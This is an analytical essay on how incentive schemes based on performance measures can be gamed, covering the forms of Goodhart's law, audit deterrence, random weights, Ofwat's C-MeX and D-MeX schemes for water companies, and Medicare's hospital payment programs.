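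**Regressional Goodhart** arises from noise in the score, even when no firm games it. The firm with the best score usually has both good service and good luck, so rewarding high scores partly rewards luck. Suppose true service quality has a standard deviation of 4 points across water companies, and survey error has a standard deviation of 3. A company that scores 10 points above the average is then, on average, only 6.4 points better, because true differences make up 16/25 of the variance in scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. In this example, a regulator could multiply each company's lead over the average by 0.64 before calculating its reward.

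**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when the proxy moves outside the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Among ordinary hospitals, shorter stays may reflect well-organised care. If a payment rule pushed a hospital to stays far shorter than any in the original data, the hospital might be sending patients home too ill. The regulator gets little warning, because the relationship may have been curved all along, with too little data to show it, or may change abruptly at some boundary.

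**Causal Goodhart** arises when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and the outcome it is meant to track. For example, water companies that text customers often during a supply failure might also restore supply quickly, because good managers do both. If the regulator orders every company to send hourly texts, companies send more texts but don't restore supply any sooner. The number of texts also stops being a useful sign of good management, because badly run companies now send as many as the others.

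**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a firm with aims of its own. For example, Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that public report cards encouraged US hospitals to avoid sick patients or seek out healthy ones, which improves a hospital's results without improving its care. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version caused by a reward a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

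The damage from this pressure depends partly on how large the gap between proxy and goal can become. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the result depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, and that long tails, which make very large gaps more likely, favour the strong form. Regulators therefore have reason to worry most about measures that a firm can change a great deal at once. A firm that redefines "complaint" could remove most complaints from its count in a day, whereas an advertising campaign might lift a rating by a few tenths.

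### Weaker incentives and better measurement

The simplest protection against gaming is to pay less for the score. In the repair example, cutting the bonus from 0.5 to 0.25 raises maintenance from 0.33 to 0.5 but lowers repairs from 1.33 to 1.0, which is a loss of real improvement. Employers often accept this loss. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) reported the prediction that jobs with many opportunities to move effort between tasks will have no explicit performance pay. For a gate, the regulator can instead spread the same money along a slope. Paying 6% over ten points gives every firm in that range 0.6% a point, but it removes the extra incentive for firms just below the gate.

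Measuring the neglected task lets the regulator keep strong incentives. If the regulator pays 0.5 per unit for both repairs and maintenance, the firm raises both to 1.0. But the maintenance measure has to be reasonably accurate. The table shows the best bonuses when customers gain 1 from each unit of either task and the regulator measures repairs perfectly. The noise in the maintenance measure is its variance multiplied by the firm's dislike of risk.

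| Noise in the maintenance measure | Best bonus on maintenance | Best bonus on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| No usable measure | 0 | 0.5 |

If a regulator measures one task poorly, the case for rewarding another task is weaker, even if the regulator measures that one perfectly. Each extra measure also costs money to collect and gives companies something new to game.

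Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested two further methods. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on fixed pay. In the water industry, one company might run the repair service for a bonus while another maintains the pipes for a fixed fee, but the two would have to coordinate and might blame each other for bursts. The employer can also restrict how workers spend their time. Similarly, a regulator could require a company to spend a set sum on pipe replacement. This protects the task without measuring its results, but the regulator must check the spending and decide how much is enough, which the company is better placed to judge.

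### When audits deter a false score

Misreporting needs a different remedy, because a firm that invents its figures can do well on any set of measures. Let *G* be the firm's gain from a false score, *p* the probability that the regulator detects it, and *F* everything the firm loses if that happens, including repayment of the gain. On average, a false score brings in *G* − *p* × *F*, and an honest one brings in nothing extra. A firm that cares only about money and doesn't mind risk will therefore stay honest if

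*p* × *F* > *G*

In the five-firm example, a false claim of five extra points would save firm B 3% of revenue, or £15 million if its revenue is £500 million. If passing a gate adds 6% of revenue, it is worth £30 million to a firm of that size just below the gate. The table shows how large the penalty must be to deter a false score.

| Gain from the false score | 10% chance of detection | 20% chance | 50% chance |
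|---|---|---|---|
| £15 million | £150 million | £75 million | £30 million |
| £30 million | £300 million | £150 million | £60 million |

These are large sums for a company that customers can't do without. If the regulator can safely impose a penalty of at most 10% of revenue, £50 million here, it needs a detection rate above 30% to deter the smaller fraud and above 60% to deter the larger one. It could also reduce the gain from fraud by shrinking the scheme's bonuses and penalties. Halving them halves the penalty needed for deterrence but weakens incentives for honest work. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted the same trade-off for managers who can manipulate their figures.

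Audits cost money and can reach the wrong result. If an audit detects a false score half the time, the regulator has to audit 40% of firms each year to reach a detection rate of 20%. For an industry of 17 companies, that is about seven audits a year, or £7 million if each costs £1 million. If auditors also wrongly accuse 2% of the honest firms they examine, an honest firm faces a 0.8% chance each year of losing £75 million, an expected cost of £600,000. Honesty then reduces the chance of a penalty from 20% to 0.8% rather than to zero, so the penalty must rise to about £78 million to deter the £15 million fraud.

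Rivals may help detect a false score, but only if it hurts them. If firm E falsely claimed 90 instead of 80, D's bonus would halve, so D would have a reason to report any suspicion. B's false climb from 60 to 65 would not reduce any other firm's bonus. Audits catch only false figures, so a company that spends its repair budget on advertising, or a hospital that turns away the sickest patients, can pass every audit.

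### Secret and random weights

A regulator can make such legal gaming harder by hiding which measures will count. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they didn't know what the examiners would ask. After English health service organisations gamed published indicators, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed in 2004 that assessors introduce more randomness.

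In Ederer and colleagues' model, a firm has two measured tasks, and the regulator wants balanced effort on both. One task costs the firm more than the other by a factor λ, such as 1.1, and only the firm knows which. If the weights are public and equal, the firm puts all its effort into the cheaper task. Even if the regulator lets firms choose among payment plans, no set of plans with fixed, published weights gets both types of firm to work on both tasks. A plan that pays extra for one task, meant for firms that find that task costly, is even more attractive to firms that find it cheap.

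Now let the regulator pay for only one task and choose it by a coin toss after the firm has done the work. If the firm dislikes risk, it insures itself by working on both. Where it does so, the gap between its two efforts is

gap = ln(λ) / (*r* × β)

Here *r* is the firm's risk aversion, β is the bonus rate and ln is the natural logarithm. With λ = 1.1 and β = 1, a firm with *r* = 2 puts 0.25 units of effort into the easier task and 0.20 into the other. With *r* = 0.5, it puts in 0.33 and 0.14. If *r* is below about 0.2, the firm puts 0.48 into the easier task and nothing into the other, as it would if the weights were public.

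Secrecy therefore works only on firms that dislike risk. A utility whose shareholders own many other companies might not dislike it much, though its managers might if their own pay depends on the result. The regulator also has to pay firms for bearing the risk. For the same total effort, a firm paid on one measure bears about twice as much variance from measurement luck as a firm paid on both. Ederer and colleagues found that published weights are better if the regulator knows which task is cheaper for the firm, if the firm is not risk-averse enough, or if the difference in costs matters more to the firm than balance matters to the regulator. Random weights do best when the difference in costs is small, when the firm strongly dislikes risk and the measures are accurate, or when luck tends to move both measures in the same direction.

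They also considered a regulator that chooses the weights after seeing the results. This produces more balanced effort than setting the weights by coin toss and exposes the firm to less risk, because a firm that neglects one task can expect the regulator to put the higher weight on it. But it also lets the regulator favour particular firms or pick the weights that cost it least. A public draw from a published list of weights would prevent that, but firms would still bear the risk of the draw.

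## Water companies in England and Wales

Ofwat publishes the weights of its scores, so its scheme is much closer to the five-firm example than to the models of secret weights. It also publishes the scores, and the payments for several years, so anyone can check how the rule works for real firms.

### From one broad score to two narrow ones

Ofwat's first composite score, the Overall Performance Assessment, combined measures of water supply, sewerage, customer service and environmental performance. Ofwat raised or lowered a company's price limits slightly according to its score, so a company could offset a poor record on sewage spills with good call handling. In 2010 Ofwat replaced the assessment with the Service Incentive Mechanism, which covered only customer service. It combined a satisfaction survey with counts of complaints and of calls that customers should not have had to make.

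C-MeX replaced the Service Incentive Mechanism in April 2020 and dropped its counts of complaints and unwanted contacts from the score. Ofwat introduced D-MeX at the same time because some water companies were giving property developers poor service. Leaks, supply interruptions, pollution and sewer flooding have separate targets, most of them absolute.

### The rules from 2020 to 2025

Half of a company's C-MeX score came from a survey of customers who had recently contacted it, and half from a random sample of the public. Within the first survey, calls about bills counted as much as calls about operational problems, such as a loss of supply. Ofwat took three points off the score of any company that offered fewer than five ways to get in touch, or fewer than three online.

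Payments ranged from +6% of residential retail revenue for the best company to −12% for the worst. Retail revenue covers billing and customer service, a small part of the water bill. Ofwat estimated that the largest possible payment was worth 0.25% of regulatory equity (the shareholders' stake in the regulated business) at Welsh Water, also called Dŵr Cymru, and 1.07% at the much smaller Hafren Dyfrdwy. Relative to equity, the same rule therefore had about four times as much effect on Hafren Dyfrdwy's investors.

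A company could receive up to 12% if it met three conditions. It had to be among the top three on C-MeX, have fewer complaints per 10,000 connections than the industry average, and score above the upper quartile of the UK Customer Satisfaction Index. The Institute of Customer Service compiles this index by surveying more than 12,000 consumers about organisations in 13 sectors, including banks and shops.

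D-MeX gave equal weight to a survey and to 29 measures of punctuality, such as the share of quotations issued on time. Payments again ranged from +6% to −12%, but were calculated on revenue from services to property developers. Contractors called self-lay providers compete with water companies to lay pipes on new estates, and they depend on those companies for connections and approvals. Fair Water Connections, which took part in Ofwat's review, pointed out that a company that lost work to these competitors also had a smaller maximum reward, because its revenue from developers fell. Self-lay providers also made up only 0.8% of survey interviews, although they and another group of competitors together accounted for about 8% of transactions.

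### Scores and payments

The table combines Ofwat's C-MeX results for 2020–21 and 2021–22 with the 2022–23 payments, in 2017–18 prices, from Ofwat's *Sector overview* (2023).

| Company | Score 2020–21 | Payment (£m) | Score 2021–22 | Payment (£m) | Payment 2022–23 (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 86.22 | +0.28 | 83.76 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Wessex | 86.09 | +2.02 | 84.82 | +1.79 | +1.61 |
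| Northumbrian | 85.76 | +2.93 | 84.46 | +2.88 | +3.37 |
| Welsh Water | 85.15 | +2.01 | 82.93 | +1.49 | +2.19 |
| United Utilities | 83.59 | +2.08 | 82.01 | +2.18 | +3.02 |
| Bristol | 83.31 | +0.16 | 82.86 | +0.34 | +0.21 |
| Anglian | 83.05 | +1.13 | 80.43 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Yorkshire | 82.78 | +0.47 | 80.41 | −0.01 | −0.51 |
| Severn Trent | 82.35 | 0 | 80.61 | +0.23 | 0 |
| South Staffs | 81.89 | −0.08 | 83.38 | +0.53 | +0.13 |
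| Hafren Dyfrdwy | 81.38 | −0.04 | 78.78 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| South West | 80.96 | −0.54 | 78.48 | −0.58 | −0.70 |
| South East | 80.70 | −0.40 | 76.59 | −0.72 | −0.94 |
| SES | 78.97 | −0.23 | 76.35 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Affinity | 77.88 | −1.55 | 76.57 | −1.04 | −1.06 |
| Southern | 74.64 | −4.91 | 72.00 | −4.16 | −3.66 |
| Thames | 72.92 | −16.75 | 68.86 | −16.03 | −13.12 |
| Average score or net payment | 81.62 | −13.4 | 79.61 | −13.2 | −9.6 |

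Payments scale with revenue, so in 2020–21 Portsmouth received £283,000 for coming first, while Northumbrian received ten times as much for coming third. Thames accounted for more than two-thirds of the penalties.

The second year is a good test of the relative rule, because only South Staffs improved its score. Sixteen companies did worse, yet seven of them received a larger bonus or a smaller penalty than the year before. Southern lost 2.6 points, but its penalty shrank by £0.7 million because Thames, at the bottom of the scale, had fallen by four points. United Utilities lost 1.6 points and its bonus grew. Ofwat called that year's results a cause for concern, but its payment rule could not penalise the sector as a whole for doing worse.

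A single very bad score affected the D-MeX payments even more. In 2021–22 Yorkshire scored 55.08, far below the next-lowest company, SES, at 77.39. Thames scored 79.64, against a median of 85.26, and paid £1.1 million. If Yorkshire had matched SES, the median would have been the same, but Thames would have paid about £4.3 million for the same service.

The industry's average C-MeX score kept falling, to 75.74 in 2023–24 and 73.99 in 2024–25, according to The Water Report's *Northumbrian leads C-MeX as industry performance falls and gap widens*. In 2024–25 Northumbrian came first with 80.36 and Thames last with 61.44. The 18.92-point gap between them was the widest since the measure began.

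No company received the higher bonus in the first two years, because none reached the cross-sector threshold. The 2022–23 payments suggest that none received it that year either. Northumbrian's £3.4 million was close to its ordinary maximum, and a doubled bonus would have been more than £6 million. In 2024–25 the best score in the industry was almost six points below Portsmouth's score in 2020–21, which had missed the threshold. Satisfaction across the economy had barely changed, so it is very unlikely that any company reached the threshold later. The threshold was probably too far above companies' scores to motivate any of them.

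In 2022–23 companies paid a net £9.6 million on C-MeX and £8.8 million on D-MeX, compared with a net £159 million on their other targets. Companies report the figures for those other targets themselves, and the same *Sector overview* gives examples of how hard it is to make them comparable. Five companies departed materially from the common method for measuring leaks. Most companies reported that they had followed the method for measuring how much water their treatment works could produce, but when Ofwat checked, only Wessex could confirm that it had used physical tests. The C-MeX surveys largely avoid this weakness because an outside agency does the interviews.

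### The 2023 argument about benchmarks

In 2023 Ofwat asked companies and consumer groups whether it should keep comparing water companies with each other. Some companies wanted to keep the relative rule because it was only three years old. Others wanted absolute targets, mostly so that they could predict their payments. Scope, the disability charity, also wanted absolute targets, because it thought a poor company should not earn a bonus just because others were worse. CCW, the statutory consumer body for water, shared that worry but feared that Ofwat would set each company its own target, and that a bad company with an easy target would then earn a bonus for service that earned a better company nothing.

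Thames proposed an extra payment for companies that improve without changing their rank. It had an obvious interest in this, but also a good point. In 2021–22 it would still have paid the maximum penalty if it had scored three points more, because Southern was 3.1 points ahead. However, a company can earn such a payment by recovering from its own decline.

CCW also supported a comparison with the rest of the economy, arguing that water customers should get service as good as they get elsewhere. Several companies called that standard unachievable. They said the index was based on interviews with too few customers of each water company, and that a monopoly water supplier is very different from a shop. Sustainability First, a think tank, objected that the data were not transparent because they were expensive to access.

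Ofwat agreed with CCW on the benchmark. It proposed that a company matching the average service provider in the economy would receive no bonus or penalty, one matching the best would receive the maximum bonus, and one matching the worst would receive the maximum penalty. Six of the 17 companies had been above or close to that average in 2021–22. Since hardly any water company would ever be the best or worst service provider, nearly all would gain from scoring one more point. Ofwat also proposed to drop the gates, which the new benchmark made redundant.

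A second dispute was over which customers to survey. Critics said that the survey of the general public encouraged companies to spend on marketing, and that it picked up anger about bills as much as service. Ofwat cut that survey's weight from half to a third. It also wanted to interview everyone who had suffered an operational incident, whether or not they had contacted the company, since some customers with sewage in their homes had found it hard to get through. Since 2025, Ofwat's rules have given two-thirds of the weight to people who contacted the company, split equally between bills and incidents. There is no separate survey of people who tried to contact the company and failed, so being hard to reach still partly protects a company from its angriest customers' ratings.

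### Why Ofwat would not score complaints

In 2023 Ofwat considered two versions of a measure based on complaint counts and rejected both. CCW has pressed for such a measure for years, and it looks like the obvious remedy for a survey that measures reputation.

A count of all complaints, it argued, would discourage companies from contacting their customers and making themselves easy to reach. A survey of people whose complaints had gone to a second stage would avoid this, but too few complaints got that far. The whole industry recorded fewer than 9,500 escalated written complaints in 2021–22, and Portsmouth recorded 16. If a survey of those 16 people had counted for a quarter of Portsmouth's score, as one option proposed, each person's answers would have determined about 1.6% of the score. A company could also have improved its survey results by persuading its unhappiest customers not to escalate.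 Telephone complaints were more numerous, but an independent audit found that companies had applied the new definition correctly only 84% of the time.

CCW made the case again when five companies challenged their 2025–30 price controls before the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which can replace Ofwat's decisions with its own. The CMA's *Final decision volume 3*, published in March 2026, records CCW's argument that complaints had risen while companies still earned C-MeX bonuses, that the energy regulator already uses complaint data, and that audited counts would be harder to game than surveys. Ofwat answered that audits had found both under-recording and over-recording, and that companies disagree about what counts as a complaint. Yorkshire had put the possible error in its own figures at 10–25%, and its auditor thought the upper end more likely. The CMA agreed that the data were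 not good enough and encouraged Ofwat and CCW to improve them in time for the 2029 price review.

Ofwat's position is persuasive on the evidence, but Ofwat had not always followed it. The third condition for the doubled C-MeX bonus was a complaint count, which had the same inconsistent definitions. This flaw never cost anyone money because no company passed the cross-sector threshold.

An error of this size in Yorkshire's figures also matters more in a relative scheme. If Yorkshire undercounts by 20% and its neighbour by 5%, the difference affects both companies' payments. The comparison would be unaffected if every company undercounted by 20%.

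### The benchmark since April 2025

The final C-MeX rule is less demanding than the one Ofwat proposed. In August 2024 United Utilities (2024) complained that under the draft version every company would have paid a penalty the year before. The final version allows for the distance by which water companies usually trail other sectors. The benchmark, the score at which a company receives and pays nothing, is

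*C* + (*A* − *W* − 5) × (*S*<sub>C</sub> / *S*<sub>W</sub>)

*C* is the average C-MeX score, *A* is the average of all organisations in the UK Customer Satisfaction Index, and *W* is the average of the water companies in that index. The last bracket converts index points into C-MeX points. *S*<sub>C</sub> is the standard deviation of the C-MeX scores, and *S*<sub>W</sub> is the standard deviation of the water companies' index scores. Ofwat subtracts 5 because it judged that water companies trail the all-sector average by about five points in the long run. It will subtract 4 in the last two years, 2028–29 and 2029–30.

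Suppose the average C-MeX score is 74 and the standard deviations are 5 and 4. If water companies trail the economy by 7.4 points, the benchmark is 74 + 2.4 × 1.25 = 77, and a company has to score three points above the average to earn anything. If they trail by only 2.2 points, the benchmark is 70.5, and most companies earn a bonus. Southern applied the formula to past years, and the CMA agreed with its results.

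| Year | Points by which water trails the all-sector average | Companies that would have earned a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 2021–22 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 2022–23 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 2023–24 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 2024–25 | 7.4 | 3 |

Under the median rule, eight companies finished above the benchmark and eight below it, however good or bad the industry was. The new rule also deals with the risk that all companies let their service slip together. If every water company in the example lost five points on both surveys, the average *C* would fall by 5 but the second term would rise by 6.25, so the benchmark would rise by 1.25 while every score fell. The company in the middle also has a reason to improve, because one more point raises its own score by 1 and the benchmark by only about 0.06 through the average.

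The CMA noted that under the formula, scores could still fall while bonuses rose, for instance if satisfaction fell faster in the rest of the economy. Sampling error in the index, which the companies can't control, now moves all 17 payments in the same direction.

Ofwat also changed the base for C-MeX payments from retail revenue to regulatory equity, so that investors in every company have the same proportion at stake. It had earlier planned a maximum reward or penalty of at least 18% of retail revenue. Under the final rules, the largest penalty is 0.4% of regulatory equity.

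Interim data for April to June 2025, the first under the new rule, put six companies in line for a bonus and eleven for a penalty, including seven for the maximum penalty. Southern argued that hostile media coverage since 2022–23 had lowered scores regardless of what companies did, and asked the CMA to raise the subtraction from 5 to 7.8 in the first year. Thames said that C-MeX measured reputation rather than performance, and a group of its investors wanted the measure withdrawn. South East asked for a regional benchmark because people in the south-east of England rate all organisations slightly lower, by 0.4 points on average.

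The CMA rejected all of these requests. It accepted that the regional difference was probably real but thought it too small to matter, and not necessarily a sign that people in the region are harder to please. It said Southern's forecast extended the recent decline and left out the large increase in investment that customers were paying for from 2025. It did accept that if seven companies finish the year at the maximum penalty, an extra point may be worth nothing to them, which is the weakness Thames had complained about under the old rule. But it considered a single quarter too little evidence to act on, and left the matter to Ofwat or the regulator that the government plans to put in its place. According to Thames, the Independent Water Commission has also recommended a fundamental change to C-MeX.

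### Property developers and Welsh businesses

D-MeX still uses the industry median. Ofwat could not find a benchmark outside the industry, since few other firms connect building sites to a network, and it had only two years of results from which to set an absolute target. Welsh Water asked for separate treatment because the laws in Wales are different, but Ofwat refused. On the services that those laws affect, customers rated English companies 7.17 on average and Welsh companies 6.97, a gap Ofwat did not consider material.

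In 2025 Ofwat reduced the weight of the punctuality measures from half of the D-MeX score to a third. These measures no longer distinguished between companies, with an average of 95.4 out of 100 in 2021–22 and about 98 in the first three quarters of the next year. Property developers and other customers gave an average score of 71.9 in the 2021–22 survey. Ofwat considers the high punctuality scores a success for D-MeX, and they may be, but the scores would be much the same if companies had learned to meet each deadline and neglect whatever it doesn't cover. Some people in the industry also told Ofwat that companies interpret the definitions differently.

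Business customers in Wales get a third kind of rule. Most can't choose their supplier, and only two companies, Welsh Water and Hafren Dyfrdwy, serve them. Until 2025 each company had a target of 4.5 out of 5 in a survey of 1,000 business customers a year. Ofwat considered comparing the two companies with retailers in England's competitive market for business customers. But English business customers had been less satisfied than Welsh ones, so the comparison would have been easier on the Welsh companies. Ofwat instead proposed to keep absolute targets, on a scale of 0 to 10, and to limit the possible gain and loss because the survey was new.

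### Interruptions, pollution and executive bonuses

The operational results for 2024–25 were mixed. CCW's *Water Mark 2025* (2025) reports that the average customer across the industry lost supply for 22 minutes and 39 seconds, 58% longer than the year before and far above the target of 5 minutes. Sewage flooding inside homes fell by 19%. Ofwat reported that, over the period from 2020, two companies cut such flooding by 70% or more, and the share of customers on companies' registers for people who need extra help rose from 2% to 12.8%.

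The target of 5 minutes is absolute and the same for every company, so it doesn't adjust for local conditions. South East Water has done worse than the median company in each of the last nine years. It asked the CMA for a target of 33 minutes in 2025–26, falling to 8 minutes by 2029–30, and blamed extreme weather and a lack of spare capacity. Ofwat replied that Affinity, a neighbour with the same weather, was among the best performers. The CMA decided that South East should have its own target, because customers were paying about £90 million for new connecting pipes that would take years to build. It also warned that a company that expects an easier target after poor results has a reason to put off maintenance, so it chose to allow exceptions only on compelling evidence.

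The Environment Agency rates the nine English water and sewerage companies from one to four stars each year. The BBC's *England's water companies get worst ever score over pollution* reported that their combined score for 2024 was the worst ever. Serious pollution incidents rose by 60%, and Thames received one star.

Under rules Ofwat made after the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025, a company may not pay its top directors a bonus for a year in which it fails certain standards. It fails if, among other things, it receives a one-star rating or has a pollution incident in the most serious category. In the first year, the ban applied to Anglian, Southern, Thames, United Utilities, Wessex and Yorkshire, mostly because of such incidents. Ofwat's *New bonus rule blocks £4m in first year of operation* reports that all six complied.

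This bar on bonuses is an absolute gate on people's pay instead of the company's revenue, so no good result elsewhere can offset a failure. Wessex came second in the industry on C-MeX in 2024–25, and its directors still lost their bonuses. One incident in the top category removes the whole bonus, so a second adds no further penalty. Directors therefore have a strong reason to prevent the first incident, but also to hope that the Environment Agency puts it in a lower category. They could also recover the money through higher basic salaries, which the rule doesn't cover.

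### Evidence about the scheme's own effect

All 17 companies joined C-MeX on the same day, so there are no similar companies outside it to compare them with. Its effect can only be judged by comparing periods, and the results contradict each other depending on the years chosen.

Ofwat ran C-MeX as a trial without payments in 2019–20. The top ten companies in the trial all scored higher in the first year with payments, by between 2.7 and 6.1 points. The payments may not have caused this rise. Ofwat declined to compare the two years because the survey methods differed. The first paid year was also the first year of the pandemic, when people may have judged their utilities more kindly. Over the next four years the average fell by 7.6 points under unchanged payment rules, so crediting the payments with the first rise would also imply that they caused the later fall.

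The satisfaction index for all sectors provides a rough comparison. It fell only from 76.8 in January 2021 to 76.1 in January 2025, so a general drop in satisfaction can't explain the water industry's decline. However, water companies also faced years of news about sewage in rivers, which other sectors didn't. Payments of this size were not enough to keep satisfaction from falling, but these figures can't show whether it would have fallen further without C-MeX.

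The formula would have produced large gains and losses even if every company had ignored the scheme. The sums therefore do not demonstrate that the scheme encourages companies to improve, although Ofwat wrote after the first year that they did.

Comparing companies with different amounts at stake is a little more informative. If the money drives service, Hafren Dyfrdwy, with up to 1.07% of its equity at risk, should have improved relative to Welsh Water, with 0.25%. But between 2020–21 and 2021–22 Hafren Dyfrdwy's score fell by 2.6 points and Welsh Water's by 2.2, and by 2024–25 Welsh Water, which has no shareholders, had reached the top three. Thames and Southern were the bottom two in both of the first two years and again in 2024–25, despite the largest penalties. This handful of companies can't show whether the money drives service, since they also differ in their history, pipes and managers.

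The 2025 rules may allow a better test. Moving every company to 0.4% of equity cut the largest possible penalty for Hafren Dyfrdwy by more than half and raised it for Welsh Water by more than half, with the other companies in between. If the payments work, service should improve most where the stakes rose most. The test will be weak because there are only 17 companies and Ofwat changed the benchmark and the survey weights at the same time. Ofwat would have had a comparison group if it had introduced the new rates at a few randomly chosen companies a year or two before the rest.

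## Payment rules for US hospitals and health insurers

Medicare, the US public insurer, compares thousands of hospitals and about 500 insurance contracts, far more than the 17 water companies Ofwat compares, so a single participant can hardly affect the benchmark. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, adjusts its payments to hospitals through three schemes and pays bonuses to private insurers through a fourth. The hospital schemes work by fiscal year, and fiscal year 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

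### Hospital Value-Based Purchasing

Under Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, CMS withholds 2% of Medicare's base payment for each hospital stay and redistributes all of it among hospitals based on a composite score (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). A hospital with an average score gets its 2% back, and one with a higher score gets more.

The score has four parts, each with a weight of 25%: deaths and complications, patient surveys, safety (mostly infections), and Medicare spending per patient. For nearly every measure, CMS takes two figures from an earlier period. The threshold is the median hospital's result, and the benchmark is the average result of the best tenth of hospitals. Under the regulations in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, a hospital earns 10 points for reaching the benchmark and 1 to 9 for a result between the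 two. It can also earn up to 9 points for improving on its own earlier result, and only the higher of the two counts. The formulas date from CMS's *Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2011):

achievement points = 9 × (result − threshold) / (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5

improvement points = 10 × (result − earlier result) / (benchmark − earlier result) − 0.5

CMS rounds both to whole numbers. The table applies them to an invented hospital, using the 2027 thresholds and benchmarks from the Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024).

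| Measure | Threshold | Benchmark | Earlier result | New result | Achievement points | Improvement points | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure patients alive after 30 days | 88.8% | 91.3% | 87% | 90% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patients who gave nurses' communication the top rating | 77.3% | 86.3% | 80% | 82% | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| MRSA infections, divided by the number predicted | 0.65 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
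| Sepsis patients who received all the recommended care | 61.8% | 86.1% | 55% | 60% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that, once its other measures are included, the hospital earns 45% of the available points for deaths and complications, 38% for surveys, 35% for safety and 20% for spending. Its composite score is the average, 34.5. In the survey part, 20 of the 100 points are for consistency, which depends on the hospital's worst survey result, so a high score for nursing can't fully make up for a low score for cleanliness.

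CMS then multiplies every score by the same factor, chosen so that total payments equal the amount withheld. In effect, each hospital receives 2% of its base payments, multiplied by the ratio of its score to an average that gives larger hospitals more weight. If the average is 30, the hospital in the example gets back 2.3%, for a net gain of 0.3%, or $300,000 on base payments of $100 million. If the average is 40, it loses $275,000.

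The regulation still divides scores by 110 before applying the factor because CMS had planned to give up to 10 extra points to hospitals that perform well and serve many poor patients. CMS cancelled those points starting in fiscal year 2026, according to WHA's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2026 Final Rule*. The divisor does not affect payments, because the factor rises to offset it.

### Known targets, unknown prices

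CMS must calculate the thresholds and benchmarks at least 60 days before the period in which it measures results. A hospital can therefore work out in advance how many points a given result will earn, whereas under C-MeX's old rule a water company had to wait until the median was known. Every hospital could beat the threshold, because it comes from past results.

What a hospital earns back still depends on the spread of all hospitals' scores (Quality Reporting Center, 2023). If every hospital in the example gained five points, the average would rise from 30 to 35 and this hospital's net gain would fall from 0.30% to 0.26%, although it had improved. But payment rises in a straight line with the score, without a cap. With the average at 30, an extra composite point is worth about 0.067% of revenue to the best and the worst hospital alike, so the scheme avoids the dead zones at the top, middle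 and bottom of the water rule.

CMS announces the standards in advance for every measure except spending per patient. It compares spending with the median and the best tenth of hospitals in the same period, so it can't release those standards beforehand, as MHA's *Medicare Quality Program Reference Guide* (2026) points out. Spending is also the only measure in its part of the score, while the part for deaths and complications has six. In the example, one more point on spending brings in about $167,000 and one more point on heart failure survival about $28,000. The four parts have equal weight, so individual measures count for very different amounts, and spending, where a point is worth the most, is the measure hospitals can predict least.

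The advance notice also makes the scheme slow to reward improvement. Payments in fiscal year 2027 depend on deaths among patients treated between July 2022 and June 2025, which CMS compares with deaths between 2017 and 2020. A manager who improves heart failure care may have left before the hospital is paid for it.

Points for improvement give a weak hospital a reason to try. The hospital in the example is below the median on sepsis care, but it earns a point for getting closer. Thames Water asked Ofwat for something similar. However, a hospital with 90% survival in both periods would earn 5 points for heart failure, one fewer than the hospital in the example earns for the same result. Improvement points also reward luck, because a hospital that had an unlucky first period will seem to improve when its luck returns to normal. A hospital might also want a poor starting figure. CMS limits that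 temptation by using most periods twice. For example, it uses 2023 as the starting point for the 2027 infection scores, but it also used 2023 results to set the 2025 infection scores.

Two other rules address problems that Ofwat has also faced. CMS can drop a measure once it has "topped out", meaning that scores at the 75th and 90th percentiles are statistically indistinguishable and overall variation is small. D-MeX's punctuality measures would be strong candidates for removal under a similar test. CMS also removes a hospital from the scheme if inspectors find on at least three occasions in the period that it has put patients in immediate jeopardy. This resembles a gate, but hospitals with low scores are better off excluded, because only participating hospitals pay into the pool and an excluded hospital keeps its 2%.

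During the pandemic, CMS gave no hospital a composite score for fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and returned the amount it had withheld from each. Redistribution cancels out a shock only if it hits every hospital equally, and the pandemic reached hospitals at different times and with different force.

### Readmissions and the median of similar hospitals

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has penalties and no bonuses. For each of six conditions and procedures, such as heart failure, pneumonia and hip or knee replacement, CMS divides a hospital's readmissions within 30 days by the number it would expect for patients with the same illnesses. It compares this ratio with a median benchmark. If the hospital's ratio is higher, then

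penalty for the condition = Medicare's base payments for it × (hospital's ratio − median ratio) × modifier

CMS adds up the penalties and expresses them as a share of the hospital's total base payments, capped at 3%. Suppose a hospital with base payments of $100 million treats 500 heart failure patients at $8,000 each, and its ratio is 1.08 against a median of 1.00. If the modifier is 1, it pays 8% of $4 million, or $320,000, which is only 0.32% of its base payments. But if CMS expected 100 of those patients to be readmitted, the hospital had eight readmissions too many, and each cost it $40,000, five times the price of a stay.

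The median comes only from hospitals with similar patients. CMS sorts hospitals into five groups by the share of their Medicare patients who also qualify for full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes. Poorer patients are more likely to return to hospital for reasons the hospital can't control, such as having no one to look after them at home. The grouping resembles Shleifer's correction for hilly terrain. The modifier keeps Medicare's total saving at what it was before CMS introduced the groups, so lower penalties for some hospitals mean higher penalties for others.

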